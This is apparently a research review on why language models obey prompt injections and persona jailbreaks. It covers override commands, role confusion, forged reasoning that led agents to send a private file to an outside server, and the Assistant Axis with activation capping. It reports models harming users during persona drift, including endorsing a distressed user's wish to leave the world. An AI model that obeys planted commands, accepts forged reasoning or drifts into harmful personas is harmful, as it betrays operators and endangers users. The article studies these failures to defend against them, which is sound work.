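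Stating the ranking outright had a more consistent effect. In an earlier version of their study *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) put both constraints in the user message, numbered them, and stated which should prevail. The six models then obeyed the favoured constraint in 52% to 81% of replies, compared with 7% to 47% under the basic system/user division. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Describing a partner's credentials to a model produced an asymmetry of only 6%, which could be chance, while stating whose judgement takes precedence produced one of 35%.

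These models therefore followed a ranking stated in plain words better than one conveyed by role tags. An override command also states a ranking in plain words, with the attacker's instruction at the top.

### The conflict inside the model

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) examined how Llama-3.1-8B represents both kinds of conflict, using 120,000 prompts modelled on those of Geng and colleagues. By about the tenth layer, linear probes on the last token of the prompt could reliably predict whether the model would follow the favoured instruction, the other one or neither. The directions that predicted the outcome of system/user conflicts had almost nothing in common with those for authority, expertise and consensus, so this model did not represent the rank signalled by a role tag in the same way as that of a chief executive.

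Zeng also measured how much each instruction's tokens raised or lowered the score of the reply's first token, and counted a conflict as detected if one instruction raised it and the other lowered it. Conflicts were detected in 25.61% of system/user prompts and 16.42% of consensus prompts, although the workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?* gives the system/user figure as 17%. The system's instruction supported the model's choice in only 10.92% of detected system/user conflicts, while the majority's instruction did so in 71.74% of detected consensus conflicts. (The paper describes these as shares of all prompts, but the 71.74% can't be, since only 16.42% of consensus prompts had a detected conflict.) Conflicts were detected more often in system/user prompts, but the model still tended to follow the user's instruction over the system's.

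Zeng then tried to give the system message the influence of a majority, using a steering vector that pointed from system/user conflicts towards consensus conflicts. In a test question about the capital of China, one instruction required fewer than five words and the other more than thirty. Steering shortened the answer whether the instruction to be brief came from the system or the user. Zeng concluded that the vector strengthened instruction-following regardless of source. But the test used a single question whose natural answer is one word, so the vector could equally have been one for short answers. Random vectors sometimes had an effect too.

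A vector built from the outcomes of system/user conflicts did better on the same model. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each of four conflicts to tell replies that followed the system from replies that followed the user, then averaged the four probes' directions. Adding the resulting vector at layer 12 raised obedience to the system from 13.2% to 53.0% of coherent replies. But in two of the conflicts, one between the JSON data format and plain text and the other between past and present tense, it worked only when the system asked for one particular option. The vector may therefore have pushed the model somewhat toward certain kinds of output as well as toward obeying the system.

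The study's probes also show that high accuracy can mean little. Across all 41 conflicts, the best probe predicted the winner with 97% balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier that saw only which conflict it was, which side the system took and how each message was phrased reached 80%. In the steering tests, the direction that best separated the outcomes was nearly useless for changing them.

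### Too much weight on the user's words

The user's advantage comes partly from attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. Each layer has many attention heads. A head gives each earlier token *t* a weight *α*ₜ, computes a value vector *v*ₜ from it, and outputs the weighted sum Σ *α*ₜ*v*ₜ. Researchers reported in 2024 that during a prompt injection, attention shifts from the original instruction to the injected one. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) show a similar pattern in one conflict over language, where attention in the later layers concentrated on the user's instruction.

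Attention weights show how much a head attends to each token, but its contribution to the output also depends on its value vectors. Zeng and colleagues therefore calculated how much each instruction contributed, through each head, to the score of the first output token. In the heads where the user's instruction contributed more than the system's, they multiplied the value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25, once, before the model began generating output.

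On the Control Illusion tests, correcting the imbalance raised the share of replies in which three models obeyed the system instruction from less than 18% to between 70% and 92%. This is good evidence that the imbalance helps cause the failure. It may also explain why stressing a constraint in the system prompt achieves so little, since adding a sentence that the constraint must always apply left the pattern of unbalanced heads almost unchanged.

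Someone has to mark which text to strengthen, because the method does not teach the model who ranks higher. The edit works just as well when it favors the lower-ranked instruction. When Zeng and colleagues strengthened the intern's constraint and weakened the chief executive's, Llama-3.1-8B's obedience to the chief executive fell from 42.1% to 14.9% on simple prompts.

Giving the user's words less weight also hurts performance, because they usually include the task. A cruder version, which reweights both messages in full, cut the same model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 66.1% to 57.6%. With a gentler setting, the score was 64.2%, and the model still obeyed the system message in 60.6% of conflicts, up from 6.8%. When the two messages agreed, the more precise version lowered scores by two points on average, but by seven to nine points on two sets of security tests.

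### How well recent models keep the order

Most of these experiments used small or old models, and newer ones do much better. Across the 32 model configurations in IH-Benchmark, McCauley and colleagues found that models followed the system's rule over a conflicting user instruction in 84.6% of tests on average, and the user's task over conflicting text from a tool in 69.6%. Pass rates were above 96% on tests without a conflict, so few of the failures were due to an inability to do the task.

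Overall scores varied widely around those averages, from 32.9% to 97.8%. GPT-5.4 upheld 98.3% of system rules, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed every test involving tool output, though both companies have since released stronger models. Qwen3-235B upheld 60.4% of system rules but only 5.4% of user tasks. Grok 4.20 also dropped, from 92.7% of system rules to 61.2% of user tasks, so a model that resists a visitor's command may not resist the same command on a web page.

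Models followed some rules much more reliably than others. They kept to permitted topics and attitudes 93.8% of the time and protected confidential information from users 82.0% of the time, but obeyed a complete ban on using tools in only 53.2% of tests. When the conflicting text came from a tool, they usually refused to leak information or take forbidden actions. They were far more likely to change the language or format of a reply, and upheld the user's requirements for these only 49.8% of the time. A planted command to print the museum's code word would fall between these cases, since the word is confidential but printing it looks harmless.

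### What the command needs, and what gives it away

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested override commands by writing the user's side of each conflict in five styles. One style gave only the conflicting instruction, and another preceded it with a command to ignore all earlier instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the command cut obedience to the system's rule to 2% or less. Gemma-4-31B still followed the system's rule at a high rate under every style, and obedience did not fall as sharply in gpt-oss-20b or the smaller Gemma-4-E4B as it did in the Llama models.

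Each resistant model followed a rule 19 to 45 percentage points more often when it came from the system message than when it was the first of two rules in a user message. The two Llamas followed it 26 and 29 points less often. Splitting the rules between two messages may partly explain this drop, since Laddha and colleagues found that doing so reduced compliance with the earlier rule in the models they tested. Even so, the command succeeded on the models where the system tag gave the rule no added authority to offset the command's wording and late position.

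An override command therefore works only if the model gives little weight to the rank of instructions, or if the rule no longer affects its output by the time the command arrives. The attacker also has to tell the model that earlier instructions exist and should no longer count. The attacker can rephrase that message, but removing it leaves an ordinary request that conflicts with a rule.

This openness makes the command easy to anticipate. The museum can tell the model to ignore override attempts without knowing how any visitor will phrase them. In IH-Benchmark, the stronger system prompts, which include such an instruction, raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% when users asked directly for a violation.

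Models can easily detect an open conflict when asked to look for one, but they rarely mention it unprompted. Laddha and colleagues found that at most 2.92% of replies to a two-way conflict flagged or hedged it. Kariyappa and Suh had a second copy of the model check only whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction. This check caught at least 98.2% of conflicts over output rules in each of three models. It caught 96.1% of security conflicts for Gemma-4-31B, 93.0% for GPT-5.3 and 79.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of compatible requests, except for Claude on output rules, where it flagged 12.2%.

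A model can detect a conflict between instructions and still follow the wrong one. Kariyappa and Suh also used an attacking model that revised its message up to eight times, based on the result of each attempt. Some attacks succeeded even after the check had triggered a warning and a fresh answer, and in almost all of those cases the check had correctly reported a conflict.

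## How text gains the authority of another speaker

A model can rank its sources correctly and still obey the wrong text if it mistakes who wrote it. Suppose a museum's chatbot guide reads a web page where someone has planted a line telling chatbots to print the museum's code word. If the line reads like an instruction from the museum and the guide takes it for one, the guide will print the word even though it still ranks its operator, the museum, above web pages.

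Ye and colleagues argue that this mistake, role confusion, makes prompt injection work. In their account, a model infers who is speaking mainly from the text's style, its position and any claims it contains about its source, and the role tag adds little. Chat software normally stops an attacker from inserting a real tag, but the attacker still controls the wording.

### What a role probe measures

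Their evidence depends on the linear probes described in the first section, which learned to recognise role tags from identical web text. For each model, the researchers used 250 passages of 1,024 tokens. A token's user score is the probability that a probe assigns to the user tag for that token. The system, reasoning, assistant and tool scores work the same way.

The researchers excluded the tags' own tokens, so the probes had to learn what a tag does to the words after it. In some models an answer always follows a block of reasoning, so a probe could have recognised answers by how late they came. To prevent this, the researchers added filler text to the other examples to even out the positions. They accepted a probe only if it recognised the tags around new web text and picked out the speakers in real conversations, which it had never seen in training.

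A high reasoning score means that a token's hidden state resembles the states a reasoning tag produces, but it does not show that the model treats the text as trustworthy.

### Style against tags

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, reasoned before each answer. With the correct tags in place, the reasoning text had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's words and 5% for the answers. With every tag removed, the reasoning text still scored 83%, even though the probes had learned only the effects of tags and the score should have dropped sharply. With the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, the reasoning text scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

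They repeated the test for user text on four models, with 200 real conversations. This time they put each conversation inside tool tags, where a command planted on a web page would arrive.

| Model | User score, correct tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
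| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Putting text inside tool tags lowered its user score by only 3 to 12 points. If tags determined the score, it would have been close to zero.

These scores do not show that the models would have obeyed the text. A tool result can contain a chat transcript, and to summarise it a model has to identify which lines a user wrote. Tags and style might produce similar hidden states because both carry information about authorship, while obedience depends partly on something else. Only testing the models with attacks could show whether the scores are related to behaviour.

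### Forged reasoning

OpenAI's Model Spec gives a model's own messages no authority, but a reasoning model has to rely on its earlier conclusions for its reasoning to be useful. Ye and colleagues tested whether models would also rely on outside text that imitated their reasoning. They added these imitations to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and sent the combined prompts to six OpenAI models from 2025.

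Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0–4% of the time, although the jailbreak figures come from OpenAI's documentation and not from the same experiment. The forgeries succeeded about 60% of the time on average, with rates above 80% on three of the models and between 17% and 52% on the three from the GPT-5 family. They succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on three models from other companies.

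The quality of the forged argument made little difference. Versions that made permission depend on something plainly irrelevant succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. A model that treated the argument as coming from an outsider would presumably have rejected more of the absurd versions.

The forgeries' style strongly affected their success. When another language model reworded them in ordinary prose but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the original forgeries had an average reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. The reworded versions scored 29% as reasoning and 63% as user text.

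Four partial rewordings gave intermediate results, lowering the reasoning score to between 42% and 75% and success to between 26% and 58%. Versions with lower reasoning scores never had higher success rates than those with higher scores. Replacing a single two-word phrase cut success by 19 points. The study attributes these success rates to gpt-oss-20b but elsewhere puts that model's rate above 80%, so the starting figure of 61% may be the average for all six models.

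Across all 626 attempts, half of them reworded, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. Much of that rise could come from the difference between original and reworded forgeries.

Forged reasoning also worked on agents. The researchers hid a command on 100 web pages, telling the agent to send a private file to an outside server. The command alone succeeded 0–2% of the time on five models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70%. The command had an average user score of 51% and the forged reasoning had a reasoning score of 84%, although both arrived as tool output.

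In the comments on *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection*, the forum version of the researchers' write-up, a member of the team described a further test in which a system prompt warned three models to watch for forged reasoning. The attack's success rate stayed at 96% on one model and fell from 97% to 92% and from 88% to 83% on the others. The models often mentioned the warning in their own reasoning and still missed the forgery, which suggests that they failed to recognise the text rather than simply ignoring the instruction. A commenter objected that all three models were too small to show the awareness of tampered text that researchers have seen in larger ones.

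The success rates describe models from 2025. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrote in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that closed frontier models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They believe these models have learned to detect text that doesn't sound like their own thinking, which is still a judgement about style. Charles Ye, the first author, who comments online as charlescye, suspects from anecdotal evidence that heavy training against attacks has made models rely less on their own reasoning. That would make a model's written reasoning a poorer guide to what it will do.

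### False statements about the speaker

Users write in many ways, so user text has no single style for an experimenter to remove. For ordinary planted commands, Ye and colleagues instead varied what the surrounding text claimed about the speaker, placing one fixed command in 212 frames. Some frames attributed the command to a user, others to a tool or the assistant, and some named no source. The user had asked gpt-oss-20b only to summarize the web page that contained the command.

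In 1,000 trials, success rose from 2% for commands with the lowest user scores to 70% for those with the highest. The scores covered only the command's words, which were the same in every trial. Frames that named a user made up 24% of all frames but all of the top 5% by user score. A plain statement about the speaker shifted the hidden states of the words after it in the same direction as a real user tag does.

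Frames that name a user might simply be better attacks for some other reason. To check, the researchers fitted a model of the chance of success, *p*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2.16 + 6.01*u* + 0.84*U* − 0.64*T*.

Here *u* is the user score on a scale from 0 to 1, *U* is 1 if the frame names a user, and *T* is 1 if it names a tool. The score helps predict success among frames that make the same claim. For a command attributed to the assistant (*U* = *T* = 0), raising the user score from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the predicted success rate from about 28% to 70%. At the same score, naming a user multiplies the odds of success by about 2.3.

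### How a system rule fades

The system score, which is relevant to the museum's own rule, depended mostly on how early a token came in gpt-oss-20b. The researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens from the start. The untagged opening words had system scores near 100%, and the scores then fell almost steadily. The real system prompt scored 5%.

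Even when the system prompt came first, its score dropped quickly from one token to the next. Position was unrelated to the tags in the probes' training data, so the model itself must have linked early text with system text, probably because system prompts nearly always come first. Ye and colleagues think this explains why the later parts of long system prompts lose priority. They tested only one model and note that companies train models on system prompts in very different ways.

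They also took 160 conflicts between a system instruction and a user instruction from the tests by Geng and colleagues. Before the model replied, they measured the ratio of its system and user scores and used it to predict whether the user would win, with an AUC of 0.74. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random case where the user wins above a random case where the user loses, so guessing gives 0.5. Prompt length gave an AUC of 0.59, and the overall size of the hidden states gave 0.60. Role scores therefore help predict ordinary failures of the instruction hierarchy, but they leave a good deal unexplained.

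### Whether role confusion is the cause

Rewording an attack and making a false claim about the speaker both change how often the attack succeeds, and both change the probe's scores. The text may cause role confusion that leads the model to obey, or it may affect the scores and the obedience separately. In the second case, the scores could still help identify which attacks will succeed, but changing the scores would not change whether the model obeys.

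That comparison comes from Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer who repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction as the originals. Mogford then tried to change the model's hidden states without changing the text, using 16 harmful requests, each with an original and a reworded forgery.

Mogford first tried steering along the probe's reasoning direction, which changed the reasoning score but not the behaviour. With the score at about 93% in both cases, reworded forgeries succeeded 25% of the time and originals 75%. Mogford took this as good evidence that role confusion was not the cause, but withdrew the conclusion after a positive control failed to show that the method could change behaviour in any direction. The control steered along the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should change behaviour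 if anything can. Pushing reworded forgeries towards compliance changed their success rate from 25% to 19%, and pushing originals towards refusal changed theirs from 75% to 62%.

Steering had been too weak to decide the question, so the second attempt used patching, which replaces hidden states from one run with those from another. Replacing an original forgery's hidden states with those of its reworded twin, at three layers, cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. Mogford then swapped only the part along the probe's role directions. When this part was enlarged enough to have an effect, the effect was no different from that of an enlarged random swap, so patching was too unspecific to decide the question either.

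Mogford still leaned towards the thermometer interpretation because about 95% of the difference between the original and reworded hidden states lay outside the probe's role directions, and because the reasoning score stopped predicting success once style was held fixed. The first reason is weaker than it sounds. Rewording changes many things besides the apparent speaker, and the role directions span only four of the hidden states' nearly 3,000 dimensions. Four random dimensions would typically contain far less than 5% of the difference. The second reason is more serious, because it suggests that the rise from 9% to 90% in the original study came largely from pooling two kinds of forgery. But with 16 requests, a success rate of 75% has a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 90%, so a modest relationship within one style could easily go unnoticed.

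Replying to Mogford, Ye (charlescye) agreed that the probe directions are measured downstream of whatever feature the model actually uses. The team's early steering results had looked good but then proved fragile. Ye maintained, however, that the paper's claim is about role confusion and doesn't require the probe's direction to control behaviour.

The defence borrows a method from economics called instrumental variables. If researchers can't change a suspected cause *X* directly, they find something else, *Z*, that changes *X* and affects the outcome *Y* only through *X*. In the simplest case, the effect of *X* on *Y* is then

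Cov(*Z*, *Y*) / Cov(*Z*, *X*),

the covariance of *Z* with the outcome divided by its covariance with the cause. In the agent trials, *Z* is the randomly chosen frame, *X* is role confusion and *Y* is success. Success can't have caused the user score, because the researchers measured the score before the model replied. Ye argued that any hidden third factor would have to vary with real tags when the words stay the same, respond to false claims about the speaker, and influence compliance. Anything that did all of this would be the model's sense of who is speaking, or a component of it.

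This argument holds only if the frame affects obedience solely through role confusion. A frame that names a user might also make the command stand out from the page or signal that a new task is starting. The frame could then raise the score and success through separate effects, even if no single factor meets all of Ye's conditions. The fitted model above reduces this worry by holding the claimed speaker fixed, but frames that claim the same speaker still differ in layout and punctuation. Ye accepted that the forged-reasoning experiment is harder to defend, since rewording changes so much at once.

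In a later experiment, another group addressed part of this problem by steering the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b directly. The group placed the same planted command after a claim that it came from a user and after a claim that it came from a tool. They then subtracted the average hidden states of the tool version from those of the user version to get a tool-to-user vector. Adding this vector to commands with the tool claim raised their success rate from near 0 to nearly 80% as the steering grew stronger. Subtracting it from commands with the user claim lowered their success rate to nearly 0.

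The group ran 50 trials at each strength, which gives the 80% rate a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%, so chance can't explain the increase. In this model, the internal change produced by a claim about the speaker is enough to cause obedience to planted commands. The vector may still include other effects of the two claims, such as a signal that a new task is starting. The experiment also provides little evidence about forged reasoning, the attack Mogford had tried to steer.

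Results from one model with 20 billion parameters may not carry over to others. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) found that steering along the direction that separates user text from tool text changed how often gpt-oss-20b followed planted commands, but not how often a version of Qwen3-30B did. Ye and colleagues had found that user text keeps most of its user score inside tool tags in both model families, so a model can show this probe result whether or not the direction controls its obedience. Strengthening directions that Russinovich instead fitted to whether a model had obeyed raised obedience by 11 to 22 points in gpt-oss-20b and 14 points in Qwen.

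The layer also matters. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related property: whether a command is to be carried out or only treated as data. A user might ask a model to do a sum or to summarise a note containing the same sum, and the role tag would be the same in both cases. Probes distinguished the two cases with an AUC of about 0.92 in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when the researchers reversed the usual link with quotation marks.

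Yu and colleagues then swapped only this component between paired prompts that called for different tools. In Qwen, the swap never changed the chosen tool at layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. A steering test at the wrong depth could therefore miss a real effect. But both prompts in each pair were genuine instructions, so a component that encoded only where text falls between instruction and data should have differed little between them. It probably also carried information about the tools.

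### Commands and characters that deceive nobody

A false claim about who is speaking is similar to an override command, since both are attempts to give text a priority it does not have. A visitor who says that the next line comes from the museum's management is trying to pass for a higher-ranking source. But a visitor can also openly ask the guide, as a visitor, to set aside its rule, and the guide may give the code word even though it has identified the speaker correctly.

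Ye and colleagues do not test that case separately. The 160 system/user conflicts come closest, because the user's instruction is user text under a user tag, but it only contradicts the system's instruction and does not demand that the model cancel it. Role confusion could still help an open override command by weakening the rule it tries to cancel. If the model no longer recognizes the later lines of the museum's system prompt as system text, the visitor's command competes with text that seems to have no special authority. The position results make this plausible for gpt-oss-20b.

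Other studies treat cases where a model obeys text without mistaking who is speaking as a separate problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes retrained role probes that flag text whose apparent speaker differs from its tag. They detected such spoofing better than probes trained directly on realistic injections, but by design they can't detect a prompt injection that doesn't imitate another speaker. In an exploratory test in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), the system score of untrusted text detected prompt injection with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.82 in a Qwen and a Gemma model, so it would miss many attacks or raise many false alarms.

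Russinovich also excludes cases of delegated authority, in which a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a document and the document contains a hostile one. The agent may correctly identify where the instruction came from, and any mistake it makes is about how far the user's permission extends.

The role confusion experiments do not test fictional personas. The night-guard request arrives under a user tag, sounds like a user and comes from one, so a high user score would be correct. The guard's lines then appear in the model's own reply. Ye and colleagues suggest that outside text might affect a model's character without giving it a command. An enthusiastic product page, for example, could make a shopping assistant more enthusiastic and readier to recommend the product. They present this in their paper as an untested direction for research. In their write-up, they mention some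 early tests in which off-putting text on food pages did not make agents less likely to buy, but text could shift other traits, such as trust and scepticism.

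## How a persona moves a model away from its default character

The museum's AI guide can correctly identify a message as coming from a visitor, rank the museum's instructions above the visitor's, and still write the code word into a scene about a night guard. One explanation is that persona framing changes whose words the model is predicting.

### The assistant as a trained character

A language model estimates the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds explain in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that developers can turn such a model into a chatbot by starting the text with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then whatever such an assistant would say. Each new message adds to the description or overrides part of it, so users can lead the model into a role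 that its designers never intended, sometimes without meaning to.

Many characters are compatible with the start of a conversation, and each message rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a player in a game of twenty questions who never picks an object, because the model does not settle on one character in advance. If the human gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the human regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. A jailbroken chatbot is not showing its true self, because the training text contains villains and rogue machines as well as helpful experts, and the model can play any of these characters.

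Base models have learned only to predict text. Companies turn them into chatbots through further training, called post-training, which rewards helpful and harmless replies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a base model can simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour this explains.

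Refusing harmful requests may be partly a trait of the Assistant character, and a persona may weaken it by making another character the more likely speaker. If so, the model's hidden states should move away from the Assistant under a persona, and reversing that move should bring back the safer behaviour.

### Measuring distance from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 characters, from consultants and tutors to ghosts and swarms. Each model answered 240 questions on different topics under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per character. A language model then judged whether each response played the character fully, partially or not at all. If a model had at least ten full responses for a character, the researchers averaged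 the hidden states over the tokens of those responses to get a vector, and they did the same separately for partial responses. A character could therefore yield two vectors, and each model ended up with between 377 and 463 in total.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or unruly characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. Each character's position was similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' default responses, collected by asking the same questions with no character assigned, lay almost at the professional end of the main direction but somewhere in the middle of the others.

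This led to a simple definition of the Assistant Axis:

*v* = *d* − *r̄*,

where *d* is the average hidden state of the default responses and *r̄* is the average of the vectors for characters that the model played fully. The position of any hidden state *h* on the axis is its projection ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, and a higher value means that the model is closer to its default character.

Part of the axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from two post-trained models and added it to the hidden states of their base versions while these completed openings such as "My job is to". The base models became more likely to describe supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and less likely to describe a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters that the models had already learned.

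### Moving a model along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers assigned the models characters that resemble the Assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger, and then steered them along the axis. When Qwen was cast as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering tended to produce mystical, theatrical prose.

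They then tested jailbreaks with 1,100 pairs of a persona and a question, taken from an existing collection that covers 44 categories of harm. The personas were characters likely to go along with the harmful request. The models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the question alone. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful responses, and steering away from it increased them slightly. Another language model judged the responses, and its labels matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

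Models steered towards the Assistant seldom refused outright. In one example, Llama played a violent environmental extremist and was asked about disrupting businesses that damage the environment. It recommended sabotage without steering, but suggested boycotts and reports to regulators when steered.

The same example shows why comparing the two success rates is a problem. Without the persona, the question could come from a peaceful campaigner, and the obvious answer is harmless. The persona changes the model's character, but it also makes clear what kind of help the user wants. The gap of more than 60 points therefore measures the effect of the whole persona prompt, and the change of character may account for only part of it.

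The steering results avoid this problem because the prompt stays the same and only the hidden states change. They are good evidence that something along the axis helps determine whether a persona jailbreak succeeds. But the axis may combine several things, because it separates ordinary, careful responses from the average of several hundred performances. A general tendency towards harmless answers would show up in it along with the Assistant's identity. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant end encodes, at least in part, a harmless character.

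### Drift without an attack

A model can also leave its default character without being asked to, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had three frontier models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but moved steadily away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

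The latest user message best predicted a model's position on the axis. A numerical summary of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next response, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. Drift over a long conversation may therefore come largely from the user's messages becoming more personal or probing, and less from any tendency of the model to keep drifting on its own.

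One test conversation shows how quickly the effect can reverse. The first user message asked Qwen to be an information broker who arranges insider trading. Qwen's position on the axis dropped, and it answered a series of unethical questions. It moved further from the Assistant when the user asked about the broker's background, and back towards the Assistant when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader might do research. After enough of these, Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently complied with the earlier ones. The persona instruction was still in the conversation, and the user had not withdrawn it.

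Drift matters for safety because some of the conversations ended badly. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that the two of them had discovered a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Language models played many of the users in these studies, so we can't estimate from these conversations how often this happens to real people.

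### Activation capping

Steering adds the same push to every token, even when the model is already behaving normally. Lu and colleagues developed a more selective method, activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant. At each chosen layer it changes the hidden state as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0).

Here τ is the lowest projection allowed, and *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1. Suppose τ is 3 and a token's projection is 1. The difference is −2, which is less than 0, so the formula subtracts −2*v*. This is the same as adding 2*v*, and it raises the projection to 3. If the projection were 5, the difference would be 2, the minimum would be 0, and the hidden state would not change. In both cases, the formula leaves everything in the hidden state outside the axis unchanged, including most of the subject matter.

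The researchers tried many combinations of floor and layers on Qwen and Llama. The best ones applied the floor to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set it at roughly the Assistant's typical position. These settings cut harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

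A 60% reduction from the original success rates would still leave the jailbreaks working about 26% to 35% of the time. The result may also slightly overstate the benefit, since the researchers picked the settings that did best on these measures. None of the benchmarks tests fiction or acting, the abilities that holding a model to its default character seems most likely to damage. The insider-trading conversation offers some encouraging evidence on that point, since with capping Qwen still played the broker but steered the user to legal alternatives or refused.

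One floor might not suit every language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computes a separate axis in each of 31 languages and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The Chinese axis had a similarity of 0.62 to the English one, the lowest of any widely used language in the study. Its average similarity to 29 other languages was 0.51, while those languages averaged 0.79 with one another. A cap built from English responses would therefore push a Chinese conversation in a somewhat different direction from the one that separates the Assistant from other characters in Chinese.

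### Which character, and not only how far

Distance from the Assistant only partly predicts harmful responses, so it isn't the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues tested two-turn conversations with 2,750 different openings, each combining a character with an unrelated question. They recorded the model's position on the axis after the first turn, then asked one of 440 harmful questions in the second. The correlation between distance and the rate of harmful responses was 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model. Distance therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation (the correlation squared).

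Responses near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm. An angel and a demon both lay further away, at about the same distance, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Leaving the default character makes harmful behaviour possible, and the new character's traits affect whether it happens.

The lenient grader, the one persona that worked well for Sahoo and colleagues, suggests that some personas can work while barely moving the model from its default character. Nobody has measured the lenient grader's position on the axis, but it is probably close to the Assistant, since evaluators, examiners and reviewers are among the closest characters. In the museum example, a guide who loves to help children finish treasure hunts could likewise be a greater danger to the code word than a ghost in the attic, even though the ghost would be much farther from the Assistant.

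*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence that the particular character matters. In models fine-tuned to have an evil character, successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated a direction associated with that character, while failed direct requests left it near baseline. In a version with a hidden trigger, the same pattern appeared only when the trigger was present. However, the measurements come from the responses, and a harmful response will naturally look more evil than a refusal. The models were also deliberately trained to have this character, so the effect may be larger than in an ordinary model.

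Suppressing a persona also may not restore refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) isolates the direction that a role-play attack adds to a harmful prompt in Falcon-Mamba-7B. This persona direction had a cosine similarity of −0.30 to the model's refusal direction, so the two were mostly separate and slightly opposed. Removing the persona direction alone barely changed the attack's success rate. Strengthening refusal alone more than halved it, to 30.0%, and doing both reduced it to 17.5%. Doing both was less effective on Mistral-7B, where the rate fell from 86.0% to 51.0%.

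This is consistent with the steering results from Lu and colleagues, because their axis may include some of what makes a model refuse. But it is evidence against the simplest version of the character account, in which the Assistant returns with its refusals intact as soon as the other character is gone.

### What stays when a character is added

A persona also may not simply replace the Assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma-3-4B with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features that are often easier to interpret than the whole. They compared the default assistant with four assigned characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote on request.

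The assigned characters kept many of the Assistant's features. The feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for all four characters, including the dog. Features for the Assistant's habits and identity were almost absent from the stories, except for one from an early layer.

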